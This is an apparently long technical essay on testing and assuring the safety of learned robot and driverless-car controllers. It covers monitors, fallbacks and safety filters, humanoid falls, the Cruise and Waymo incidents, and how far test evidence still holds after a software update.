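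A monitor can have a high average detection rate and still miss the most dangerous failures. If nine in ten failures are dropped boxes and the rest involve a kneeling person, a monitor that catches only the dropped boxes still detects 90 per cent of failures. In a million tasks, it misses ten failures, all involving a kneeling person.

Training a monitor on the policy's own data makes sense because the monitor only has to recognise that an input is new, whereas the policy has to choose a movement even when it has seen nothing similar. But the monitor can do this only if its input still contains whatever makes the situation new. The image features in FAIL-Detect come from a network that Xu and colleagues trained jointly with the policy. If that training made the features insensitive to the shine on a floor, a wet floor will look familiar to the monitor. Xu and colleagues also found that their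 learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

A vision-language model has learned from a much broader collection of images than the policy, so it probably shares fewer of the policy's gaps. But it can't detect a person whom the robot's cameras don't show. Wan and colleagues find that, in general, signals from inside the policy take little compute and are available at every moment, but they measure the policy and only indirectly indicate how the task is going.

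Using different kinds of sensors is a stronger solution. A laser scanner can detect a kneeling worker whose clothes blend into the background of a camera image. In Tempe, Volvo's separate braking system might well have prevented the death if Uber had not switched it off. But different sensors can still share a blind spot, because neither a camera nor a scanner will detect someone completely hidden by a shelf. The company has to test the sensors together on the same difficult cases.

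A monitor can check physical limits without recognising the cause of the trouble. For example, a rule might require a raised box to stay at least one metre from any person. The monitor subtracts one metre from the measured distance to get a margin, and a negative margin means the robot has broken the rule. Wan and colleagues describe systems that apply such rules to a predicted path to give an earlier warning. The systems measure the errors in earlier predictions and subtract a suitably large error from the margin. This is another use of conformal prediction, and it also depends on new situations resembling the old ones. A limit on contact force needs no prediction and no person detector, but it takes effect only after the robot has touched someone.

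The company also has to measure how well its monitor detects dangerous failures, but its million trials contain none. It could provoke some with a dummy, under the conditions that its simulations identified. If the monitor caught 29 independent failures in a row, this would support a detection rate of at least 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for the kinds of failure the testers had thought to provoke.

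I would therefore rely mainly on separate sensors and physical limits to prevent injuries, and use learned monitors as an additional check and to catch ordinary task failures. Some of the most useful checks are simple. For example, the carrier could compare how quickly it slows down with how quickly it should. On a wet floor, this would reveal the loss of grip the first time the carrier braked, and it could then drive more slowly. The check would come too late only if the carrier first braked on the wet patch because someone was already in its way.

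## Demonstrating that the robot fails gracefully

An alarm only helps if the robot then switches to a simpler, safer behaviour, called the fallback. The fallback should bring the robot to a safe state, such as standing still with the box lowered. Testers can trigger the fallback by unplugging a camera or stepping into the robot's path, so they don't have to wait for a one-in-a-million task.

### Stopping, carrying on and something in between

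A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by going to a safe state and staying there, as a bench saw does when its blade runs down after a power cut. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault. Airliners need this because they can't stop in mid-air. Other machines continue with reduced function. For example, a driverless car that loses one of its laser scanners might drive on slowly until it finds somewhere to park.

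Fail-operational designs are expensive because nearly every part needs a working duplicate. Koopman and Wagner suggest a cheaper option for driverless cars, a "safing mission", in which a simple backup system only has to take the car to the roadside or stop it in its lane. This takes a few seconds, which leaves very little time for anything else to break. If a backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during a ten-second stop is one in 3.6 million.

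The backup also has to be working when the stop begins. If the company checks it only at the start of each eight-hour shift, an emergency will come about four hours after the last check on average, and the chance that the backup is already broken will be about one in 2,500. That is roughly 1,400 times the chance that it breaks during the stop, so testing the backup more often reduces the risk far more than making the stop slightly shorter.

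EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards. If the warehouse robot is holding a box at shoulder height, a category 0 stop may drop the box unless the arm has brakes that close without power. A category 1 stop gives the robot time to lower the box. A category 2 stop lets the robot hold the box still, but only while its motors and software keep working.

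### Overruling the learned controller

In the Simplex design, a learned controller runs the robot most of the time, with a much simpler backup that engineers can check by conventional means. A switch transfers control to the backup before the robot reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

The engineers therefore have to know where that point is. The warehouse carrier needs 1.05 metres to stop on a dry floor and 1.8 metres on a wet one, so a switch that assumes a dry floor could act 0.75 metres too late when the floor is wet, even with both controllers working as designed.

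A checker is simpler still because it can only stop the controller. Koopman and Wagner pair a learned controller with a checker that contains no machine learning and shuts the controller down if it leaves a defined safe range. They assign every safety requirement to the checker, so an error by the learned controller may reduce the robot's working time but should not hurt anyone. They used this design to enforce a speed limit on an unmanned ground vehicle, and say the hard part is defining "safe" cleverly enough.

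Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* also describes a checker, a separate onboard system that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks paths that break them. But the checker is itself based on AI, so Waymo has to validate a second learned component, and the company doesn't report how often the checker intervenes or misses something.

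A safety filter changes the learned controller's commands instead of rejecting them. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built one for a robot arm that works next to people:

1. The policy plans several movements, and the filter turns them into one smooth path.
2. The filter calculates where the arm would be if it followed the path for one more instant and then braked to a stop along it.
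3. It calculates everywhere the person could be during that time, given their measured position, the measurement error and a maximum human speed.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm moves on for that instant. If they do, the arm carries out the stop that the filter approved an instant earlier.

The filter repeats its check up to 1,000 times a second and always has an approved stop in reserve. For tasks that involve touching someone, it permits contact below an energy limit of 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away and 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap. For a moving part of the arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.1 metres per second.

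Römer and colleagues tested two policies on sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a person's hand, and feeding. Without the filter, the arm violated the limits in every run, for 56 per cent of the time on average. With the filter, it never violated them in 120 runs, and its success rate stayed at about 80 per cent. By the rule of three, that many runs without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of up to 2.5 per cent, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, though the researchers tried the robot with a real person separately.

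The arm's success rate held up because the filter only slows the arm along its path. A common alternative, the control barrier function, pushes the arm away from the person. With this method the robot completed only 43 per cent of the sorting runs, compared with 80 per cent when the filter braked the arm along its path. Römer and colleagues found that the pushes often left the arm in positions unlike any in the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering. An intervention that prevents a collision can therefore make the policy less reliable for the rest of the task.

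The proof covers only people whose position the robot can measure and who move no faster than the assumed maximum. It also relies on the arm being harmless once it stops.

### Three thousand demonstrations instead of three million hours

A demand is an occasion when the learned controller would do something dangerous and the fallback has to prevent it. If every demand reaches the fallback, the arithmetic is simple:

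> dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × chance that the fallback fails on a demand

Suppose the warehouse robot needs its fallback once per 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one dangerous failure per million hours, which is the company's target.

The company needed three million failure-free hours to support the target directly. By the rule of three, it would need only about 3,000 successful demonstrations to support a limit of one fallback failure in 1,000 demands. These would take 250 hours at five minutes each, including the time to reset the robot. The company also wouldn't have to explain what goes on inside the neural network, since the argument holds even if the network misbehaves fairly often. Assessors of the Sizewell B reactor made the same kind of claim when they accepted one failure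 in 1,000 demands for its protection system.

The company's million one-minute trials, which total 16,667 hours, may already provide evidence about the demand rate. If the fallback was active throughout and had to act no more than nine times, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most one demand per 1,000 hours.

The final claim holds only if both limits are right. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the combined claim is guaranteed only 90 per cent confidence. Raising the confidence in each limit to 97.5 per cent guarantees 95 per cent overall. The company would then need about 3,700 demonstrations and no more than eight demands in its log, which is still little testing for the claim it supports.

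### What the calculation leaves out

A fallback can't help if nothing activates it. If the fallback works perfectly but the monitor misses one demand in ten, the robot will still fail dangerously once per 10,000 hours, 100 times as often as the target allows. Missed demands and fallback failures together have to stay below one in 1,000 demands. Pressing the stop button 3,000 times doesn't test the monitor. Testers have to create the danger itself, by putting a dummy in the robot's path, and count a success only if the robot detects the dummy and stops in time.

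False alarms also activate the fallback, so a fallback that carries any risk of its own needs a monitor that rarely raises them. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of one-minute tasks does so three times an hour. This is only annoying if the robot pauses for a moment. But if the fallback is a sudden stop that injures someone once in 1,000 activations, the false alarms alone would cause three injuries per 1,000 hours, or 3,000 times the target.

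The demand rate also changes with the operational profile. If a new customer's staff work much closer to the robots and demands become ten times as common, the fallback must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands to meet the same target. The company would need 30,000 demonstrations to support that.

The most serious objection is that whatever causes the demand may also defeat the fallback. Suppose that 5 per cent of demands arise because the robot skids on a wet floor, and that the fallback, which brakes, fails half the time on a wet floor and never on a dry one. It then fails in 2.5 per cent of all demands, 25 times the limit. If the testers ran all 3,000 demonstrations on a dry floor, the fallback would pass every one, but the fleet would have a dangerous failure almost every day instead of the one a month the company had calculated. If 5 per cent of the demonstrations were on a wet floor,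 the testers could expect the first failure after about 40.

Safety engineers already allow for shared causes of failure in conventional equipment. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, use a common-cause factor of 10 per cent for duplicated safety components, meaning that one in ten dangerous failures of one component also disables the other. With this factor, two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together about once in 10,000, rather than once in a million as they would if their failures were independent. For a learned controller and a fallback that use the same camera, 10 per cent could well be too low.

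The approach still has value because it replaces one enormous test with several smaller ones. But the company has to do all of them and draw its demonstrations from the conditions that cause real demands. These conditions are rare, so the company may know little about them. The near misses in its trials and the failures found in simulation are probably the best place to start.

### Provoking the trouble

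Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults to see how a system responds. In software, testers can feed an interface values it should never receive. Koopman and Wagner list corrupted laser-scanner data, clocks that jump or run backwards, results that are not valid numbers, and old data that the software fails to reject. In their experience, fault injection commonly exposes defects that extensive field testing has missed, including basic design errors and missing backups.

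Faults that are harder to detect are often more useful tests. The software can easily raise an alarm if the warehouse robot's camera is unplugged, because it receives no image, but if the camera freezes, it keeps receiving a normal image of an empty aisle. Testers should try both, and should also smear the lens, cover half of it and let it mist over.

Testers also have to vary when they trigger a fault. A robot that copes with a fault while driving with an empty gripper may do much worse with a box halfway onto a shelf. If testers always wait for a convenient moment to cut the power, perhaps to spare the robot, their demonstrations will be easier than real emergencies.

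Staged intrusions test the whole safety response, from the sensor detecting a person to the robot standing still. Ding and colleagues at Siemens set up a cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carries small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guards the open side. They planned 20 to 30 trials for each of eight situations, including someone crossing the curtain while the robot walks, picks up a cube or puts one down. So far they have reported trial results only for a lost connection between the robot and its safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

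Twelve successes in 12 trials are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. Even 30 successes in 30 trials would only lower that limit to 9.5 per cent. The calculation above requires a hundred times as many trials, each of which someone has to stage.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine is harmless once its power is off. A wheeled carrier without power rolls to a halt, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect, a problem that Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap.

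They illustrate the gap with a conventional emergency stop from Siemens, which cuts power through two monitored switches with a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, balancing software replaces the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The robot needs this software to stand safely, but a fault in it may be the reason for the stop.

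Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's standing halt to a category 1 stop, but it looks closer to category 2 because the robot needs power to stay upright.

Stopping abruptly is also risky. If the robot has one foot in the air, it usually has to put it down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can topple it. In this cell, the mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1 second. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, including detection and typical wireless delays. With the longest delay the system allows before it treats the connection as lost, their figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain is based on a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second. The curtain would therefore have to stand about 2 metres from the robot, plus an allowance for the robot's own movement towards the person, but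 the entire workspace measures only 3 by 1.5 metres.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked at which moments in a task a humanoid can stop safely. They recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then copied moments from these recordings into a simulator and triggered the fallback, which makes the robot stand upright with its arms in a set position.

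When the stop was triggered at evenly spaced moments in simulation, it failed about 35 per cent of the time. The robot seldom fell. Usually its arms hit something on the way to their set position, because the fallback took no account of the surroundings, although it performed well in open space. In the company's calculation, a fallback may fail once in 1,000 demands, but this one would fail about once in three if the demand came at a random moment.

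Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognise these moments, so that a robot could stop before it entered one. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments but misjudged 30 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. The researchers again used simulated stops to determine which moments were unsafe, and they have not yet connected the network to the robot's controls.

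They argue that a stricter threshold, which raises accuracy on unsafe moments above 99 per cent in simulation, meets the requirements of SIL 2, a grade used in functional safety standards. That claim goes too far, because the percentage describes sampled moments in a simulator, while a safety grade also depends on the hardware, the development process and how the system handles its own faults. At that threshold, the network also misjudged 38 per cent of safe moments. In a separate test, accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 89 to 75 per cent when the simulated floor had more grip than in training.

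### Learning to fall

A humanoid can't always stay upright. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) classifies 126 recorded accidents between people and humanoids. The largest group, with 18, is falls onto a person. Another six accidents happened while a robot was stopping or restarting. These figures cover only recorded accidents and don't measure how often a humanoid falls on someone per hour of work.

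If an 80-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 to 0.2 metres above the floor, it releases about 550 joules. This is roughly 2,000 times the limit that Römer and colleagues used for contact with a free hand.

Letting the robot go limp is usually the worst option for its hardware. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an uncontrolled collapse scored worst on all three damage measures. On two of the three, including contact force, a controller without special training for falls did worse than one that held a default pose. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) also found the highest accelerations and joint forces when the motors went slack, with several impact peaks above 400 newtons.

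Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained one network to predict when a G1 can no longer avoid falling and another to control the fall. The second network learned to lower the pelvis first, brace with the elbows and turn the hands out of the way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, instead covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with pads that are soft in normal use but stiffen on impact. These are some of the results:

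| Study | Test | Without protection | With protection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Peak contact force, simulated; robot keeps trying to walk | 4,036 N | 1,279 N | 68% |
| Meng and colleagues | Peak contact force, simulated; joints only resist movement | 3,138 N | 1,279 N | 59% |
| Meng and colleagues | Peak impulse, real robot; joints only resist movement | 367.1 N·s | 286.1 N·s | 22% |
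| Wang and colleagues | Peak pressure on floor, real robot | 122.8 MPa | 71.6 MPa | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues | Peak pressure on a punching bag struck by the arm | 19.4 MPa | 8.0 MPa | 59% |

The 68 per cent reduction comes from simulation and is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. The real robot's 22 per cent is a reduction in impulse, which is force added up over time, relative to a passive fall. A fall can spread the same impulse over a longer period and produce a much lower peak force, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In simulation, the impulse was 18 per cent lower than in the same kind of passive fall, which agrees reasonably well with the real result.

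Meng and colleagues aimed to protect the robot. During training, they penalised impacts on the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as those on the shins and shoulders, but did not penalise hitting a bystander. In some falls, the robot flings out an arm or twists its waist by 180 degrees, which may protect a camera but hit somebody nearby. The prediction of a fall came, on average, 0.41 seconds before the robot hit the ground. Even a person who reacted instantly and moved at 1.6 metres per second would cover only 0.66 metres in that time, about half the robot's height.

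False alarms would be a bigger problem here than for a carrier that only pauses, because they would make a stable robot drop to the floor. The predictor wrongly classified 0.06 per cent of stable moments as falls. At 50 predictions a second, this would be 108 errors an hour. That rate comes from simulated robots under strong disturbances, and ordinary walking would probably produce far fewer errors. The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed the real robot, but they don't report how many pushes they tried.

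The system works only on nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so that a robot can adapt its fall and recovery to the terrain, which could help on stairs and kerbs.

Pads protect a bystander better, since they work regardless of what the software does. The punching-bag result is the closest of these tests to an impact with a person, though a bag can't show whether the blow would break a rib. Pads spread the load but don't reduce the robot's weight, so they would do little for someone pinned underneath it.

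Padding also makes testing much more practical. Unprotected robots were severely damaged after one or two falls, while the padded robot fell more than 30 times without visible damage. At two falls per robot, 3,000 demonstrations would severely damage 1,500 unprotected robots.

Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, has designed its 176-pound (80-kilogram) 4NE1 to protect people nearby. If a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, its founder says in the story carried by Mint. A vertical collapse should endanger a smaller area than a fall to one side, but the story includes no test results. A buyer could ask Neura to cut the power at random moments during walking and lifting, and record how far from the robot's feet any part lands.

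Other companies avoid the problem. Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder says the robot will not fall. A wheeled robot may be the better choice for a warehouse with flat floors until someone can show how often a two-legged robot's fallback fails. An international standard on humanoid stability is not due until 2028.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her. The taxi detected a person and stopped, but it misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped beneath it (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

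Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because other vehicles may hit a car that stays in a traffic lane. Cruise's fallback did this when any movement was dangerous. The car had already reached a better state when it first stopped.

The demand-rate calculation leaves out this dependence. The crash both created the demand for a fallback and put the woman where the fallback would injure her. Cruise could have demonstrated thousands of successful pullovers after simulated side impacts and learned nothing about this case, because none would have had a person under the car.

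A fallback should count as a success only once everyone involved is out of danger, so demonstrations should continue until then. Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. According to the findings of a law firm's review, which Cruise later published, Cruise staff had played or tried to play a video of the whole event but had not pointed out the dragging. The review found no proof that they intended to mislead. A tester who stopped recording when the car first stopped would also have left out the dragging, and would have counted the fallback as a success.

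Engineers could require the car to stay where it is after any collision until someone confirms that nobody is underneath. This would probably have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave more cars stopped in traffic, waiting for confirmation from people who may be busy.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Two years later, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

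Seven thousand successes are more than twice the 3,000 demonstrations in the company's calculation, though Waymo doesn't report how many attempts went badly. Testing one car at a dark signal probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Asking for help and waiting is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but it became harmful when many cars did it at once, because they shared remote staff and streets.

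The warehouse company could have this problem as well. At one demand per 1,000 hours, its fleet of 10,000 robots would average 33 demands a day. If a lighting failure at several large sites made 2,000 robots request help within a minute, the company couldn't use that average to work out how many operators it needed. The fleet's monitors already produce about 69 alarms a minute, almost all of them false. With 50 operators on duty, each taking 30 seconds per request, the company could handle 100 a minute, so the extra 2,000 would take more than an hour to clear. With 35 operators, just enough to keep up with the usual alarms, clearing them would take more than a day.

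Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, questions whether the waiting cars had reached a safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he notes that some appeared to have stopped in intersections and active lanes, where they blocked one another. He wants SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, which a level 4 car has to reach without human help. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, where the system can rely on a person to take over.

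Smith also speculates that a poor system for queuing requests could make the delays spiral. If one car blocks five others, for instance, an operator should help that car first, even if the others asked earlier.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early deployment and is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next one. But Waymo doesn't say how often a confirmation prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much safety is lost when the cars ask less often.

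The warehouse company could rehearse such an event before its launch. It could fill a closed building with robots, switch off the lights during a busy shift and time how long its operators take to clear the route to the fire exit.

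## Whether the evidence survives a fix, an update or a new place

If the rehearsal goes badly, or a search in simulation finds a collision that also happens on the real robot, the company's engineers will probably retrain the controller. The robots will then run a network that was not tested in any of the million trials, and the company will have to decide how much its old results still count.

### How a repair changes behaviour elsewhere

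A programmer who fixes one branch of a conventional program can often list the other parts that depend on it. A neural network uses the same parameters to respond to almost every input, so changing them to correct one response can alter many others.

A very small controller is enough to show this. Suppose it looks for three features in the shape ahead, adds up their weights and stops the robot if the total is at least 1:

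| Feature | Weight before retraining | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and close to the floor | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Wrinkled surface | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rounded outline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Discarded plastic wrap has the first two features and scores 1.1, so the robot stops for it needlessly. The engineers retrain the controller, using no images of people, until the wrap scores 0.5. The usual training method changes the weights of the features present by equal amounts, so both weights fall by 0.3. Because a worker kneeling in dark clothes has the first and third features, their score falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and the robot no longer stops for them.

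A real network has far more features, and nobody chose or named them, so two scenes that look unrelated to an engineer may have many in common. Developers usually mix old examples into the new training data, which protects the network's performance in the situations those examples cover, but the company's old data contain no kneeling workers. Training a new network from scratch doesn't avoid the problem either. Training starts from random values, so two networks can produce the same outputs on nearly all the examples and still differ elsewhere.

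### The update that made Waymo's cars pass school buses

An update can also expose a fault in an unchanged component. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for these buses, then drove on too early. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

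Waymo's cars already had features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With these predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction and drove it past the bus to clear the way. Waymo says this behaviour first appeared with that release. It recalled 3,067 cars and knew of 12 citations but no collisions.

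Engineers testing a new prediction method would naturally check whether its predictions had improved. They would also have needed to test how every component that uses those predictions would respond, including one that had caused no known trouble with school buses, because a car that had waited correctly for a thousand buses in July might not have done so in September.

### Starting the count again

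Littlewood's cautious answer is to count only failure-free operation since the last change. This requires no assumption about what the change did, but it takes a lot of operation. The company needs 180 million failure-free tasks to support its target, which would take the planned fleet 90 days. If the company updates the controller every 30 days, each version will do only 60 million tasks. Even if there were no failures, the company could not rule out a rate of three dangerous failures per million hours, three times the target.

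No version would stay in use long enough to meet the target on its own record. The company could update less often, but its robots would then keep known faults for longer.

### Arguing that little has changed

The company could instead try to measure how much the retraining changed. It can feed the recorded sensor data from its million trials to both controllers and compare their commands. This replay is a better test than usual because, as long as both controllers give the same commands, the robot would move the same way and its cameras would record the same images.

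The new controller can be dangerous only in tasks where the old one was too, or in tasks where the two behave differently. This gives a simple limit:

> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of tasks in which the controllers differ

Suppose the old and new controllers differ in 2 per cent of the million recorded trials. The limit on the new controller's failure rate is then just over 2 per cent, which is useless as a safety claim, but the company now knows which 20,000 trials to repeat. If the new controller completes them all safely, the company again has a record equivalent to a million clean trials.

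Two networks almost never give exactly the same continuous commands, so the engineers have to decide how large a difference they can ignore. Even a small difference can grow in a closed loop, as it can in imitation learning. If the company keeps adjusting the controller until it passes these trials, it can't count them as independent evidence.

An assessor might skip the comparison and judge that the new version is no worse. Suppose the assessor was 95 per cent confident in the old version and is 90 per cent confident that the update did no harm. If the 5 per cent and 10 per cent doubts don't overlap, confidence in the new version could be as low as 85 per cent. The company could check the 90 per cent figure by counting how many of its earlier updates made some dangerous behaviour more common.

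### Rerunning old failures

Nearly every developer keeps a collection of past failures and runs each new version through it. This takes little effort and catches faults that come back. It is less likely to catch new faults that don't resemble old ones, and the results can mislead if the developers also trained on the collection. One of Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoids had learned to survive all its recorded failures but still fell over in other situations.

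Such a collection could hardly have caught the school-bus fault before the August release because, by Waymo's account, there were no earlier cases to put in it. Developers should therefore rerun difficult trials that the robot passed as well as those it failed. For the warehouse robot, the reruns would include every trial in which a person was close to its path, with small changes to the person's position and timing.

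### Releasing in stages

A company can also install an update on a few robots first and extend it to the others if nothing goes wrong. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini analysed this approach mathematically in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). They asked how much confidence a developer of driverless cars can draw from limited operation without accidents when it plans to operate more widely. They found the approach substantially sound under certain conditions, which they identified.

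A simple case shows how the reasoning works. Suppose an assessor has initial confidence θ that the new version has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate q per task. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m tasks will also be clean is:

> [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so the cautious assessor uses the value that makes this chance smallest. A very high q would have shown itself already, and a very low one would probably stay hidden during the next stage too, so the worst value lies in between. These are the resulting minimum chances of a clean next stage:

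| Size of next stage, compared with clean operation so far | Initial confidence 90% | Initial confidence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| The same | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| Ten times | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| A hundred times | 90.5% | 51.6% |

Suppose the warehouse company tries an update on 100 robots for a week and then installs it on all 10,000. The fleet will do a hundred times as many tasks in its first week as the trial robots did. Even if the trial had no dangerous failures, an assessor who began with 90 per cent confidence can be only 90.5 per cent confident that the fleet's first week will have none. A clean record would justify much more confidence if the company expanded the release gradually, with no stage much larger than all the earlier stages combined.

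If the initial confidence is zero, the minimum chance is also zero, however long the clean record is. The company therefore needs some other reason to trust the new version, such as the comparison of commands. The calculation also requires the controller to stay the same and the later stages to have the same operational profile as the earlier ones, which they won't if the company gives an update to its quietest customers first.

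Staging limits the harm from a bad update. If the new version fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, a first stage of 100 robots would have about 1.4 dangerous failures in a week, while the full fleet would have 140. But a small first stage can easily miss a rarer fault. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports an average of 1.5 school-bus violations a week in Austin during the school year. If only 5 per cent of the cars there had received the August software, the first violation would have taken an average of 13 weeks to appear. Waymo did not deploy that release broadly until mid-September, and the first school-bus event it knows of came on 22 September.

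### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes show how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked. The company began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025.

Thirteen Waymo cars entered closed work zones on three dates the following spring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find the root causes.

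In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The stated defect was that a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. On 16 June, Waymo began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

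According to the amended recall report, Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, four days before all its cars had the new software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September.

The cars soon began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind them. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder.

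Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving that same day to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to an account of the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). Three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, and Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo said the encounters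 on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of the month. It reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents either, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

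The other recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car correctly stopped at the officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and once they had cleared, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. The software had not kept the officer's instruction in force while the officer was hidden, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history when it reclassified her. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

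### Counting encounters instead of miles

Waymo's overall crash record is very good, but it can't show whether a fix for closed lanes works. A car that drives into a work zone and out again without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics. Driving more miles doesn't help much, since most miles have no lane closures.

To judge the fix, we need to know how many closures the cars have met since it was made, and how many they handled correctly. By the rule of three, 300 closures without a failure still leave open a failure rate as high as 1 per cent per closure. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a day would send an average of one car a day in among construction workers. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 closures, the cars would have to handle 30,000 without a failure.

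Outsiders know roughly how often Waymo's cars failed at closures, but not how many closures the cars encountered. The eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November amount to a failure rate of 10 per cent if the fleet encountered 80 closures, but 0.01 per cent if it encountered 80,000. Waymo could let outsiders calculate the rate by publishing the number of closures.

The company should count different closures, not each car that passes the same one. The thirteen entries in spring happened on only three dates, and the three cars on 5 November entered the same closure. If three cars pass each closure on average and always behave alike, 300 clean passes count as only 100 closures, and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

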